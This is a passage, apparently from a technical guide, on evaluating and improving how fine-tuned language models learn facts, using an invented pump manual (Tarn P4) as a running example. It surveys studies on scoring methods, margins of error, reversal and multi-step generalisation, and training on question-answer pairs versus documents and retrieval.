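Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference, usually after software has removed differences in capitals and punctuation. It is easy to run and repeatable, but it rejects some good answers. When Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that exact match had rejected, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer and 4 were more or less specific than the reference. If the same proportions applied to the Tarn P4 test, up to 5 of the 52 percentage points marked wrong would be worth rechecking. Exact match works best for questions whose answer is a single number, as long as the software treats "1,800 h" and "1800 hours" as the same.

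Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, but random guessing scores about 25% when there are four options. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, a score of 48% means that it can answer (48 − 25) / 75 of the questions, or about 31%. The score from guessing is higher when some options are implausible, so the wrong seal intervals should be figures that other pumps really use. Multiple choice also only tests whether the model can pick the right answer from a list, while a mechanic needs it to produce one.

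Judge models can mark free-text answers, but their mistakes shift the score. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses an old correction from medical testing:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − share of wrong answers passed) / (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

Correcting a reported 48% for the judge's errors gives (0.48 − 0.07) / (0.95 − 0.07), or about 47%. The errors nearly cancel because, out of 126 answers, the judge wrongly passes about five and wrongly fails about three. They don't cancel for the untrained model, whose reported 8% becomes about 1%, so nearly all its apparent successes could be the judge's mistakes.

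The formula gives 102% for the ceiling of 97%, which is impossible. A judge that fails 5% of right answers can't pass 97% of them on average, so either chance has raised the figure or the judge makes fewer errors on answers written with the page in view. If its error rates were the same for all three scores, the correction wouldn't change the gain, because it subtracts one fixed number from each score and divides the result by another.

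But a judge's error rates often differ from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality as the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. The invented judge's quality is 0.88 by this measure. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on just one model could lead a tester to conclude confidently that the better model was worse. A fine-tuned model tends to give shorter answers than one that hasn't been fine-tuned, so the tester should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

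Correcting a judge's verdicts takes a sample of answers marked by hand. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 hand-labelled examples to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704. The judge's estimated error rates are uncertain, which widens the margin of error. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers marked by hand, the margin on the Tarn P4 score grows from about 9 points to about 11. For a test of 126 short answers, it seems simpler to mark them all by hand and keep the judge for larger tests.

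### Strict scoring

A model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly. Strict scoring counts a fact only if the model answers every wording correctly. The average over all wordings can be high while the strict score is much lower.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewording affects accuracy on about 1,000 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. A model wrote the rewordings, and software discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed two checks of meaning. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording and 37.4% on average across wordings. It answered 25.0% correctly in every wording and 49.2% in at least one. Random choice of tokens doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers used settings that give the same answer each time.

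The strict score depends on how many wordings of each question are tested. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would pass 66% of facts with four wordings but only 35% with ten. A strict score is hard to interpret unless the number of wordings is reported. Faulty rewordings lower the score further, because a single question whose meaning has changed can make the model fail that fact.

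The 126 questions about trained facts on the Tarn P4 might cover 42 facts, each asked in three wordings. If the model answers all three wordings correctly for 14 of the 42 facts, its strict score is 33%. The strict score is more useful to an operator who can't control how mechanics phrase their questions.

### How far chance could move the score

A different set of questions about the same manual would have given a somewhat different score. For independent questions, the standard error measures this variation:

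standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score and multiplying it by 1.96 to get a 95% margin. For a score of 48% on 126 questions, the standard error is 4.5 points and the margin is about 9, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 39% to 57%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 questions.

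The formula fails in small tests, especially when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions about one section correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate, gives a range of 84% to 100%. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many tests and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and that Wilson intervals did better.

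Even the 9-point margin is too optimistic for the Tarn P4, because the questions aren't independent. A model that has learned the seal interval will probably get all three wordings right, and one that hasn't will probably miss all three, so the extra wordings add less information than new facts would. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. With three wordings and a ρ of 0.6, the design effect is 2.2. The 126 questions then give about as much information as 57 independent ones, and the margin grows from 9 points to 13.

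The standard error can be larger when many questions share a passage. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

Questions from the same manual form a group because they share a layout, a vocabulary and perhaps a badly scanned table. A test on a single manual can show how well the model learned that manual, but it can't show how well the method works on others, however the results are analysed. Testing the method requires several manuals, preferably many, because the usual correction for grouped questions gives margins of error that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

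Comparisons are more precise when both models answer the same questions. Suppose a second set of training pairs raises accuracy from 48% to 55%. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. But if the second model got 15 questions right that the first missed, and missed 6 that the first got right, the margin calculated from those differences alone is about 7 points. That is the same size as the improvement, so the result is borderline even before allowing for groups among the questions.

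Asking each question several times and averaging the marks also reduces noise, though it can't make up for having few questions. In Miller's worked example, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. None of this accounts for chance variation in the training itself, which the tester can measure only by training the model more than once.

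### A test plan for the Tarn P4 manual

The numbers below match the invented results above.

1. Choose 62 facts at random from the whole manual, including its tables. Keep 20 of them out of the training pairs, and check that no pair gives them away.
2. Ask a technician who hasn't seen the pairs to write one question for each fact. Have a generator from a different developer write two more wordings, and check by hand that all three ask for the same thing. This gives 126 questions about trained facts and 60 about withheld ones.
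3. Put each question to the untrained model 20 times with varied examples in the prompt. Replace any fact that it always gets right.
4. Repeat the questions with the relevant page in the prompt. Read every wrong answer and correct faults in the questions or the answer key.
5. Fix the questions, the key and the marking rules before training starts. Decide now, for instance, whether "1,800 hours" is acceptable for "1,800 operating hours".
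6. Train one model on the Tarn P4 pairs and a control on the same number of pairs from unrelated manuals. If the budget allows, train each three times.
7. Put the questions to both with no document supplied. Shuffle the answers together and mark them by hand, without knowing which model wrote which.
8. Report the scores before and after training, the ceiling, the control and the gain, with margins that treat the three wordings of a fact as one group. Give the strict score beside the average, and list the facts that the model missed in every wording, so that the engineers can check whether the pairs covered them.

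## How far the learned facts reach

The 48% in the invented test doesn't show which kinds of question the model could answer. It might have answered every question worded much like a training pair and failed all the others. The questions below are also invented. The first uses the exact wording of a training pair, and the later ones move further from it. The Tarn P6 is a second fictional pump, whose seal lasts 2,400 operating hours.

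| Distance from the pair | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | How often does the seal on a Tarn P4 pump need replacing? | Every 1,800 operating hours |
| Rephrased | When is the seal on my Tarn P4 due for a change? | After 1,800 operating hours |
| Reversed | Which Tarn pump needs a new seal every 1,800 operating hours? | The Tarn P4 |
| Near-identical options | Is the Tarn P4's seal interval 1,600, 1,800, 2,000 or 2,400 operating hours? | 1,800 |
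| Applied to a situation | A Tarn P4 has run 1,950 operating hours on one seal. Is a change overdue? | Yes |
| Combined with a second fact | Which needs seal changes more often, the Tarn P4 or the Tarn P6? | The Tarn P4 |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because models often do worse on reversed questions than on applied ones.

### New wordings

In FineTuneBench, Wu and colleagues tested the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google offered in November 2024. They used two kinds of new fact (recent news and details of invented people) and two kinds of changed fact (revised medical guidelines and renamed functions in a software library). Each fact had one training pair, which the models saw up to 30 times. OpenAI's models gave these shares of correct answers:

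| Facts | Question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Same wording | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News | Rephrased | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Invented people | Same wording | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people | Rephrased | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Renamed functions | Same wording | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Renamed functions | Used in a line of code | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| Medical guidelines | Same wording | 96% | 60% | 72% |
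| Medical guidelines | Applied to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |

Tests that reused the training questions would have suggested that the services taught new facts almost perfectly. Each fact had only one wording in the training data, so nothing there distinguished the fact from that wording, and these results probably understate what ten varied pairs could achieve. The OpenAI models memorised the pairs within 10 to 20 passes, but longer training kept improving their answers to modified questions.

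Changed facts were harder to use than new ones. GPT-4o learned that the recommended age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 for adults without other conditions. When the researchers described a healthy 72-year-old, it still recommended the vaccine and gave the old threshold of 60. Similarly, a model that already knew a pump's earlier seal interval could keep using it after learning the new one.

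The models also applied some learned facts to questions where they didn't belong. One news pair gave the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 as 103 degrees Fahrenheit. When Wu and colleagues changed the year to a future one, the model still answered 103. The OpenAI models handled at most 10% of such questions correctly. A model trained on one pump manual might likewise give the Tarn P4's interval for every pump in the range, so a test should include some pumps that the manual doesn't cover.

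In tests by Wu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash could reproduce at most 6% of the training pairs about new facts. Jan and colleagues had more success in May 2025, when they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on one pair per fact and it answered 54% of reworded questions correctly. Wu and colleagues had left most of the fine-tuning service's settings at their defaults, which may explain their poorer result.

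### Reversed questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each statement had 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. The largest model's results were:

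| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers trained the model on statements that put a name before its description, then asked for the name by giving the description. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Yet models could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt.

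This may be because the training loss on the pair about the Tarn P4's seal raises the probability of "1,800" after "Tarn P4", but not the probability of "Tarn P4" after "1,800". *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods and found that reversal worked only when the model had to predict the entity that the fact starts from. Even then, the hidden states suggested that the model had stored the two directions as separate entries.

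Training on a pair in each direction therefore lets the model recall that fact both ways, but it doesn't teach the model to reverse other facts. Berglund and colleagues included 30 extra facts in both orders, and the model still couldn't reverse the rest. In a second study of the invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on questions that described half of the people and asked for their names. Accuracy on the other half stayed near zero, even with five shuffled versions of every biography. It improved only when the biographies put some details before the name.

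Two other remedies change the training text more generally. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed with names kept intact. The models did much better on reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different data recipe to raise a billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50%. For a manual, it seems simpler to have the generator write the reversed pairs.

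However, not every fact has a valid reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a reversed question is a fair test only if the original fact supports it. The Tarn P4 page doesn't rule out another pump with an interval of 1,800 hours. If the Tarn P2 has the same interval, the answer "the Tarn P4" is incomplete, and training on it would make the model less likely to mention the P2. The generator needs the intervals for every pump in the range before it can write this pair. Facts that identify a single product, such as a part number, are safer to reverse.

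### Near-identical options

A model can seem to know a fact that it has only guessed from a name. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, designed a test that exposes such guesses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on 1,260 question-answer pairs about the software library Lamini. The model answered about 82% of ordinary test questions correctly, counting correct answers that included unnecessary detail, but those questions closely resembled the training questions.

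The researchers then chose 39 function names from the library and put each through up to four tests, dropping any function that failed one:

| Test | Functions that passed |
|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 23 of 39 |
| Name the function that does a described task | 9 of 23 |
| Pick the function from five similar names | 1 of 9 |
| Recognise its similarity to a function in another product | 0 of 1 |

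The function names explain much of the early success. Twenty-three functions had names that indicated their purpose, such as "add_data" and "cancel_job", and the model described 20 of these correctly. It correctly described only 3 of the other 16, which had names such as "test_cache", and failed the next test on all three. Random guessing among five names would get about two of nine right, so getting one right is no evidence that the model had learned it. In the last test, the model agreed that a Lamini function and a function from another product both filter data, then denied any similarity.

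We can learn little about current models from these results, but the design is worth copying with one change. It is better to ask every question about every fact than to drop facts that fail a test, because a fact that fails one test might pass a later one. For the Tarn P4, the answer options could differ by a single condition: maximum inlet pressure 6 bar, maximum outlet pressure 6 bar or minimum inlet pressure 6 bar. A model that has learned only to connect the pump with "6 bar" would have to guess.

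### Applying a fact

Jan and colleagues compared four ways of presenting their 126 facts in training: question-answer pairs, sentences with a blank to fill in, French sentences to translate into English, and sentences to convert into JSON, a structured data format. They tested each model with reworded direct questions and with application questions, which required using the fact in a broader context. For the fact that Donald Trump had 34 felony convictions, the application question was how many United States presidents had felony convictions.

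Each cell gives the share of direct questions answered correctly, then the share of application questions:

| Model | Pairs | Blanks | Translation | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% / 24% | 21% / 12% | 14% / 12% | 7% / 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% / 30% | 40% / 19% | 12% / 12% | 29% / 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% / 23% | 36% / 24% | 22% / 9% | 17% / 20% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 56% / 24% | 35% / 8% | 20% / 19% | 25% / 23% |
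| Qwen2.5 3B | 45% / 21% | 40% / 14% | 14% / 9% | 23% / 19% |

Training on question-answer pairs gave every model its best score on direct questions, and every model except Gemma its best score on application questions. The paper reports an average of 48% on direct questions after this training, but the rows in its table average 53%. The average on application questions is 24%. Before training, the four small open models answered between 2% and 16% of the direct questions correctly, so training on translations added little.

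It's hard to say how much of the drop comes from having to apply the fact. Some of the application questions also reverse it. For example, the fact that Russia granted asylum to Assad, the former Syrian leader, became a question about which Middle Eastern leaders had recently received asylum from Russia. Several questions ask for complete lists, which require other facts. The judge model was given only the trained fact, so it could check whether that fact appeared in the list but not whether the rest of the list was right. Jan and colleagues also don't report how the model scored on these questions before training.

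Larger models learned more from the same pairs. On direct questions, the Qwen2.5 models scored 38% at 1.5 billion parameters, 45% at 3 billion, 63% at 32 billion and 72% at 72 billion. Even the larger models did much worse on application questions.

Wu and colleagues' yes-or-no questions isolate the problem better. After training on an invented person's weight, a model was asked whether that person weighed more than 150 pounds. Accuracy rose from 38% to 45% for GPT-4o mini and from 57% to 61% for GPT-4o, but fell from 63% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Guessing would score about 50%. Yet GPT-4o mini recalled 89% of the facts about these people when the questions were reworded.

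Allen-Zhu and Li found the same weakness in models that could recall nearly every birth date. They fine-tuned the models to say whether a person was born in an even month. Although there are only 12 months to classify, accuracy on other people was 75.9% with 10,000 people in the training examples and reached 95.3% only with 50,000. Comparing two people's university subjects on an arbitrary ranking was harder, and accuracy was 53.9% with 50,000 people. Some models could give a person's full birth date but not the year alone. The year always came last in the date, so these models had learned to produce it only after the month and day.

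A model trained on a question-answer pair about the Tarn P4's seal interval may therefore be unable to tell whether a seal is overdue, even if it can state the interval.

### Combining two facts

Whether a model can combine two facts depends partly on whether it learned one of them in pretraining. To say what temperature the Tarn P4's seal can withstand, a model could combine the trained fact that the seal is fluorocarbon with general knowledge about fluorocarbon. If the training pairs also mention a fictional chiller, the Brae 2, that contains a Tarn P4, the model must combine two trained facts to say how often the chiller's pump needs a new seal.

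In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether language models could combine separately trained facts about fictional couples. The models learned from some training pairs that Russ was married to Hay, and from others that Hay was born in the city of Showing, with 30 wordings of each question. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two smaller models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they knew both facts and had trained on two-step questions about 450 other couples. The models did well when they could write out the steps.

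Llama 3 8B did better when one of the facts came from pretraining. In one test, it learned the favourite programming languages of fictional people and then had to name the creators of those languages. Across many tests of this kind, it answered about 20% of two-step questions immediately. It could have answered at most about 65%, because it knew only that share of the general-knowledge facts.

Putting both facts in the same training document also helped. The final answer then appears in the same text as the first name, so the model can learn a direct connection between them. An engineer could do this by writing a pair about the chiller with the answer "The Brae 2 contains a Tarn P4, whose seal needs replacing every 1,800 operating hours."

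One possible reason for the failures is that the model's layers process the text one after another. If the model stores the spouse in a later layer than the birthplace, it finds the spouse too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the first facts into early layers and the second facts into later ones, but the models still failed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model may find the linking entity correctly but not use it in later layers.

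A more convincing explanation, from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), is that fine-tuning teaches a model to state the linking entity but doesn't put it into the form that the next step uses. In one example, a model learns that a person has become a citizen of Japan, the linking entity, and must then name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters stated new facts like this one correctly at least 97% of the time, but each answered only 30% of the two-step questions correctly. When examples of multi-step reasoning were added to the training data, the models answered 27% to 34% correctly.

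Shi examined the hidden states at phrases such as "the country she is a citizen of". In one of the models, even after fine-tuning, the state was closer to the new entity's state than to the old one's in only 38% of questions. Replacing it with the state the original model computes for the new entity's name corrected many of the answers. Shi then added a loss term that makes the two states similar. This raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%, compared with 51% to 54% for the original models on the same kind of question using facts from pretraining. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 38% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78% with the added term.

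On a version of Balesni and colleagues' test in which one fact came from pretraining, the new loss raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%. The model scored 67% when given the linking entity.

The method relies on the model already having a useful representation of the linking entity. The model has one for Japan and fluorocarbon but not for a newly invented pump, so Shi's results don't show that the method would work for the Brae 2 question. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on a synthetic corpus and found that a standard model answered almost no two-step questions if the linking entity was missing from its two-step training examples.

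Comparisons also need two facts. Wu and colleagues tested five models on questions such as which of two invented people was heavier, taller or older, and none clearly improved after fine-tuning. This fits the weak multi-step reasoning in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

### Adding inferences to the training data

Models can often draw inferences from facts in their prompt that they can't draw after training on the same facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared Gemini 1.5 Flash fine-tuned on a set of facts with the same model given those facts in its prompt. On reversed questions about the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, the fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the model with the facts in its prompt made almost no mistakes.

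The researchers also built a more connected set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of real ones. Putting the facts in the prompt again gave better results overall than fine-tuning did for rewordings, reversals and deductions. The model got some reversals right after fine-tuning alone, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusion. Both methods worked poorly for categories with only one fact in the material.

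Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from its prompt to improve the training data. A model rephrased and reversed individual sentences. It also received the whole training set in its prompt and wrote out what followed from combining one document with the others. Fine-tuning on the original material plus these inferences closed much of the gap with putting the facts in the prompt, and in many cases did better. The tests used only one model family and were multiple choice, so the gains may be smaller when a model has to write its own answers.

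A generator could do the same with pump manuals. With the Tarn P4 and P6 pages in its prompt, it could write a pair about which pump needs more frequent seal changes. But 200 pumps make 19,900 comparisons for each property, so engineers would have to choose the ones users are likely to ask about. A judge model would need both pages to check such a pair. To test whether the trained model can make new comparisons, engineers would need some that the generator left out.

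### Letting the model reason first

Writing out intermediate steps closes much of the gap for applied and combined questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li's models wrote a person's birth month before answering whether it was even, accuracy after training on 10,000 people rose from 75.9% to 94.2%. When they wrote out the steps for comparing university subjects, accuracy after training on 50,000 people rose from 53.9% to 99.6%. Training on worked examples hardly improved the models' immediate answers to the comparisons, so they still had to write the steps when answering.

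The training pairs should therefore show the reasoning steps. For the question about a Tarn P4 that has run 1,950 operating hours on one seal, the training answer should be "The seal interval is 1,800 operating hours, and 1,950 is longer, so the change is overdue" rather than just "Yes."

Reasoning helps less with reversed questions, because "1,800 hours" may not give the model a useful first step. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8% of the time. GPT-4 could find the previous verse in the Bible, though, by recalling the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. A model might similarly answer the reversed pump question by listing the Tarn range and recalling each pump's interval. This would work only if the model could list the range, so a training pair that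 lists every pump would help.

Telling a model to reason before answering adds little if it already does so. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that telling one such model to "think step-by-step" raised its scores by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of general factual questions.

Reasoning can also produce a plausible answer that the model never learned. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model might infer a fact about an early concert by the band Oasis from knowing the band's home city and something about the clubs there. If a model inferred the Tarn P4's seal interval from those of similar pumps, its answer could easily be wrong, but a mechanic could check the written steps against the manual. Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by favouring lines of reasoning that contained no false statements. Generating the reasoning takes time,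 which reduces the speed advantage that trained knowledge can have over retrieval.

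## Pairs compared with documents and with retrieval

In 2023 there was good experimental evidence for the advice to use retrieval for facts. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested three models with 7 billion parameters on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November of that year, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from short sections of Wikipedia articles. The researchers either let the models retrieve those sections or trained them on the text:

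| Model | Untrained | Trained on articles | Trained with ten paraphrases | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained with paraphrases, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

After training on the articles, Llama 2 scored slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Accuracy rose with each added paraphrase, but retrieval was still much more accurate. Training also made the models worse at using retrieved text. On exam questions in five established subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, usually by less than 7 points.

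The test on recent events suited retrieval because each question came from a single section, so finding that section meant finding the answer. The training consisted of continued pretraining on articles, without question-answer pairs, and used little text by later standards. Researchers now often generate hundreds of times as much text as they start with.

### The same facts in five forms

Zhao and colleagues compared pairs with articles directly in their experiments on Gemini 1.5. They invented facts about real and fictional people, animals and companies, then taught them in five forms:

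- question-answer pairs
- longer conversations that contained a pair
- encyclopedia-style articles
- role-play, in which the subject of the fact answers questions about itself
- reasoning problems, with worked answers that use the fact as an intermediate step

Each form had about 10,000 characters of text per fact, the length of roughly a hundred short pairs, so no form had more text than another. Of the six tests, three used direct, conversational and role-play questions, two had the model fill a gap in an article or finish a sentence from one, and one used reasoning problems. The researchers kept a test item only if the model, given the information in its prompt, answered it correctly five times out of five. The "nearly 4,000" experiments in the paper come from running all six tests on each of about 700 fine-tuned models.

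Models generally did best on tests that resembled their training, except that models trained on question-answer pairs beat models trained on articles even at filling gaps in articles and finishing sentences from them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble recalling a fact it learned from the middle of a long text. Their explanation fits the results with the invented biographies.

Training on reasoning problems gave the best results on the reasoning test, though scores on that test were low with every kind of training. On direct questions, reasoning problems worked less well than question-answer pairs. An engineer who wants a model to have both abilities probably needs to train it on some of each.

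Numbers were harder to learn than categories, especially from articles. The models' wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but weren't close. For example, one model gave the number of donors to a campaign as 912 instead of 578. The same proportional error would change the Tarn P4's seal interval from 1,800 operating hours to about 2,800, which a mechanic might well believe.

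Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000 (20 facts on each of 200 subjects), even though the amount of text and the number of training passes grew too. The fall roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of facts cut accuracy by about the same fraction. Zhao and colleagues trained with LoRA, so the capacity of the adapters may explain part of the fall.

### Half pairs, half documents

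Han and colleagues tested the effect of far more generated text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens of generated text about 265 long stories, over 400 times the length of the stories themselves. The stories come from QuALITY, a reading test with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. The generated text took four forms: question-answer pairs, plain rewrites, and two kinds of more structured document.

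One of these was EntiGraph, a method from *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). The generator lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a document, then writes about how they relate. A manual with 20 such entities has 190 pairs of them to write about. For the Tarn P4, one text might discuss the coolant and the seal, and another the seal and the maintenance schedule.

The other was Active Reading, which Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. The generator first lists ways to study a particular document, such as making a timeline, and then rewrites the document in each of those ways.

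When the 8-billion-parameter model generated its own training text, it learned more per token from pairs than from any of the documents. Using a 70-billion-parameter generator instead hardly improved the pairs but improved the documents by 4.5% on average, which closed the gap. Every form gave diminishing returns, and the best reached about 62%, below the 65.3% that the untrained model scored with retrieval.

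A mixture of half pairs and half Active Reading documents did better than either alone. It matched retrieval at 350 million tokens and reached 67.0% at 700 million. The researchers then gave the generator a question to focus on in each rewrite, which raised the score to 68.2%. These two scores are 1.7 and 2.9 percentage points above retrieval, which the paper reports as relative gains of 2.6% and 4.4%. Without a question, rewrites tend to return to the same prominent topics. For the Tarn P4, the question "Why can't I fit a rubber seal?" would lead to a text about the coolant instead of another summary that starts with the service interval.

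To find out why the mixture worked, Han and colleagues replaced the pairs about the stories with pairs about fictional patient records. The model still learned more about the stories than from story documents alone. This suggests that pairs teach a model how to recall what it has learned, for instance by explaining what it remembers before choosing an answer. Pairs about the stories worked better still, so pairs also teach content.

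The researchers also compared gradients, the directions in which different training examples would move a model's parameters. In a small model, pairs about stories and pairs about patients had gradients in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. Pairs and documents about the same subject had a similarity of at most 0.26. Some of the similarity between pairs may come from their shared layout, but the result fits the idea that a model learns different things from pairs and from documents.

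An experiment in *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the content matters more. The researchers trained a model on an IBM manual, with and without pairs about its first three chapters. The pairs raised closed-book accuracy on those chapters from 52.8% to 79.2%, but only from 66.0% to 68.6% on the other two. This difference may be exaggerated, because the same prompt generated the training pairs and the test questions, and some pairs were probably near-copies of test questions. Even so, training a model on pairs about one pump probably won't help it much with questions about another pump's manual.

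### Training together with retrieval

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and two more tests, LongHealth (400 questions about patient records) and FinanceBench (150 questions about company reports):

| Test | Model | Retrieval alone | Training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
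| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Most of the differences between training alone and retrieval alone are small. A score on 150 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the FinanceBench results are too imprecise to show which method is better. The safer conclusion is that training caught up with retrieval. The evidence for combining the two is stronger, because the combination scored highest every time and beat retrieval alone by an average of 5.9 points. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, by contrast, training had made retrieval less effective. The change may be due to the newer models, the pairs or the much larger amount of text, but no experiment has tested these explanations separately.

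Putting the whole story in the prompt would have been a stronger baseline than retrieval, which passed the model the eight best chunks. A story averages only 6,000 tokens, so it would have fitted. Rakotonirina and colleagues got their best average accuracy with the full text in the prompt.

Han and colleagues estimate that larger models need less generated text to match retrieval on the stories. The amount needed is 102 times the length of the original text for a model with 14 billion parameters, 142 times for one with 8 billion, and 813 times for one with 1.7 billion. These figures are extrapolations, since the runs stopped at about 55 times the original. By this estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 7 million tokens of generated text for a Tarn P4 manual of 50,000 tokens.

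### The disagreement over Active Reading

Lin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on Active Reading documents and reported scores of 66% on the SimpleQA questions that Wikipedia can answer and 26% on FinanceBench. The improvements they report imply that ordinary fine-tuning scored about 16% and 10%. In their tests, Active Reading documents also worked better than question-answer pairs generated by the same small model, whereas Han and colleagues found the opposite.

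Han and colleagues suspect that the earlier pairs did badly because their answers were short and had no explanations. When they removed the explanations from their own pairs, accuracy was poor. Their account is plausible, but they didn't retrain a model on the earlier pairs. Their test also told the model to explain its reasoning before answering, which is what pairs with explanations train it to do. Zhao and colleagues had already found that models do best on tests resembling their training, so explanations might matter less on a test that asked for the answer alone.

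*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any difference between pairs and Active Reading. Pairs scored 89.6% and Active Reading 90.3% on questions about Wikipedia passages, and 52.3% and 51.8% on the QuALITY stories. It seems that how the pairs are written can matter more than the choice between pairs and documents.

Researchers also disagree about whether a small model learns more from a larger model's documents or from its own. Lin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned less from documents written by a 70-billion-parameter model than from documents it had written itself, while Han and colleagues found the larger model's documents clearly better.

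### Fixed prompts

Tang and colleagues' own method, SPA, uses the same seven prompts for every document. One produces pairs of probing questions and answers. With the other six, the generator explains the key concepts, makes a mind map, draws out implications, invents a case study, writes a discussion between two readers, and explains the text as a teacher would.

The comparison used 200 Wikipedia passages with 974 questions, and the same 265 stories as Han and colleagues. All the trained models answered closed-book:

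| Training text | Wikipedia passages | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% | Not tested |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.6% | 52.3% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% |
| EntiGraph | Not tested | 56.2% |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% |

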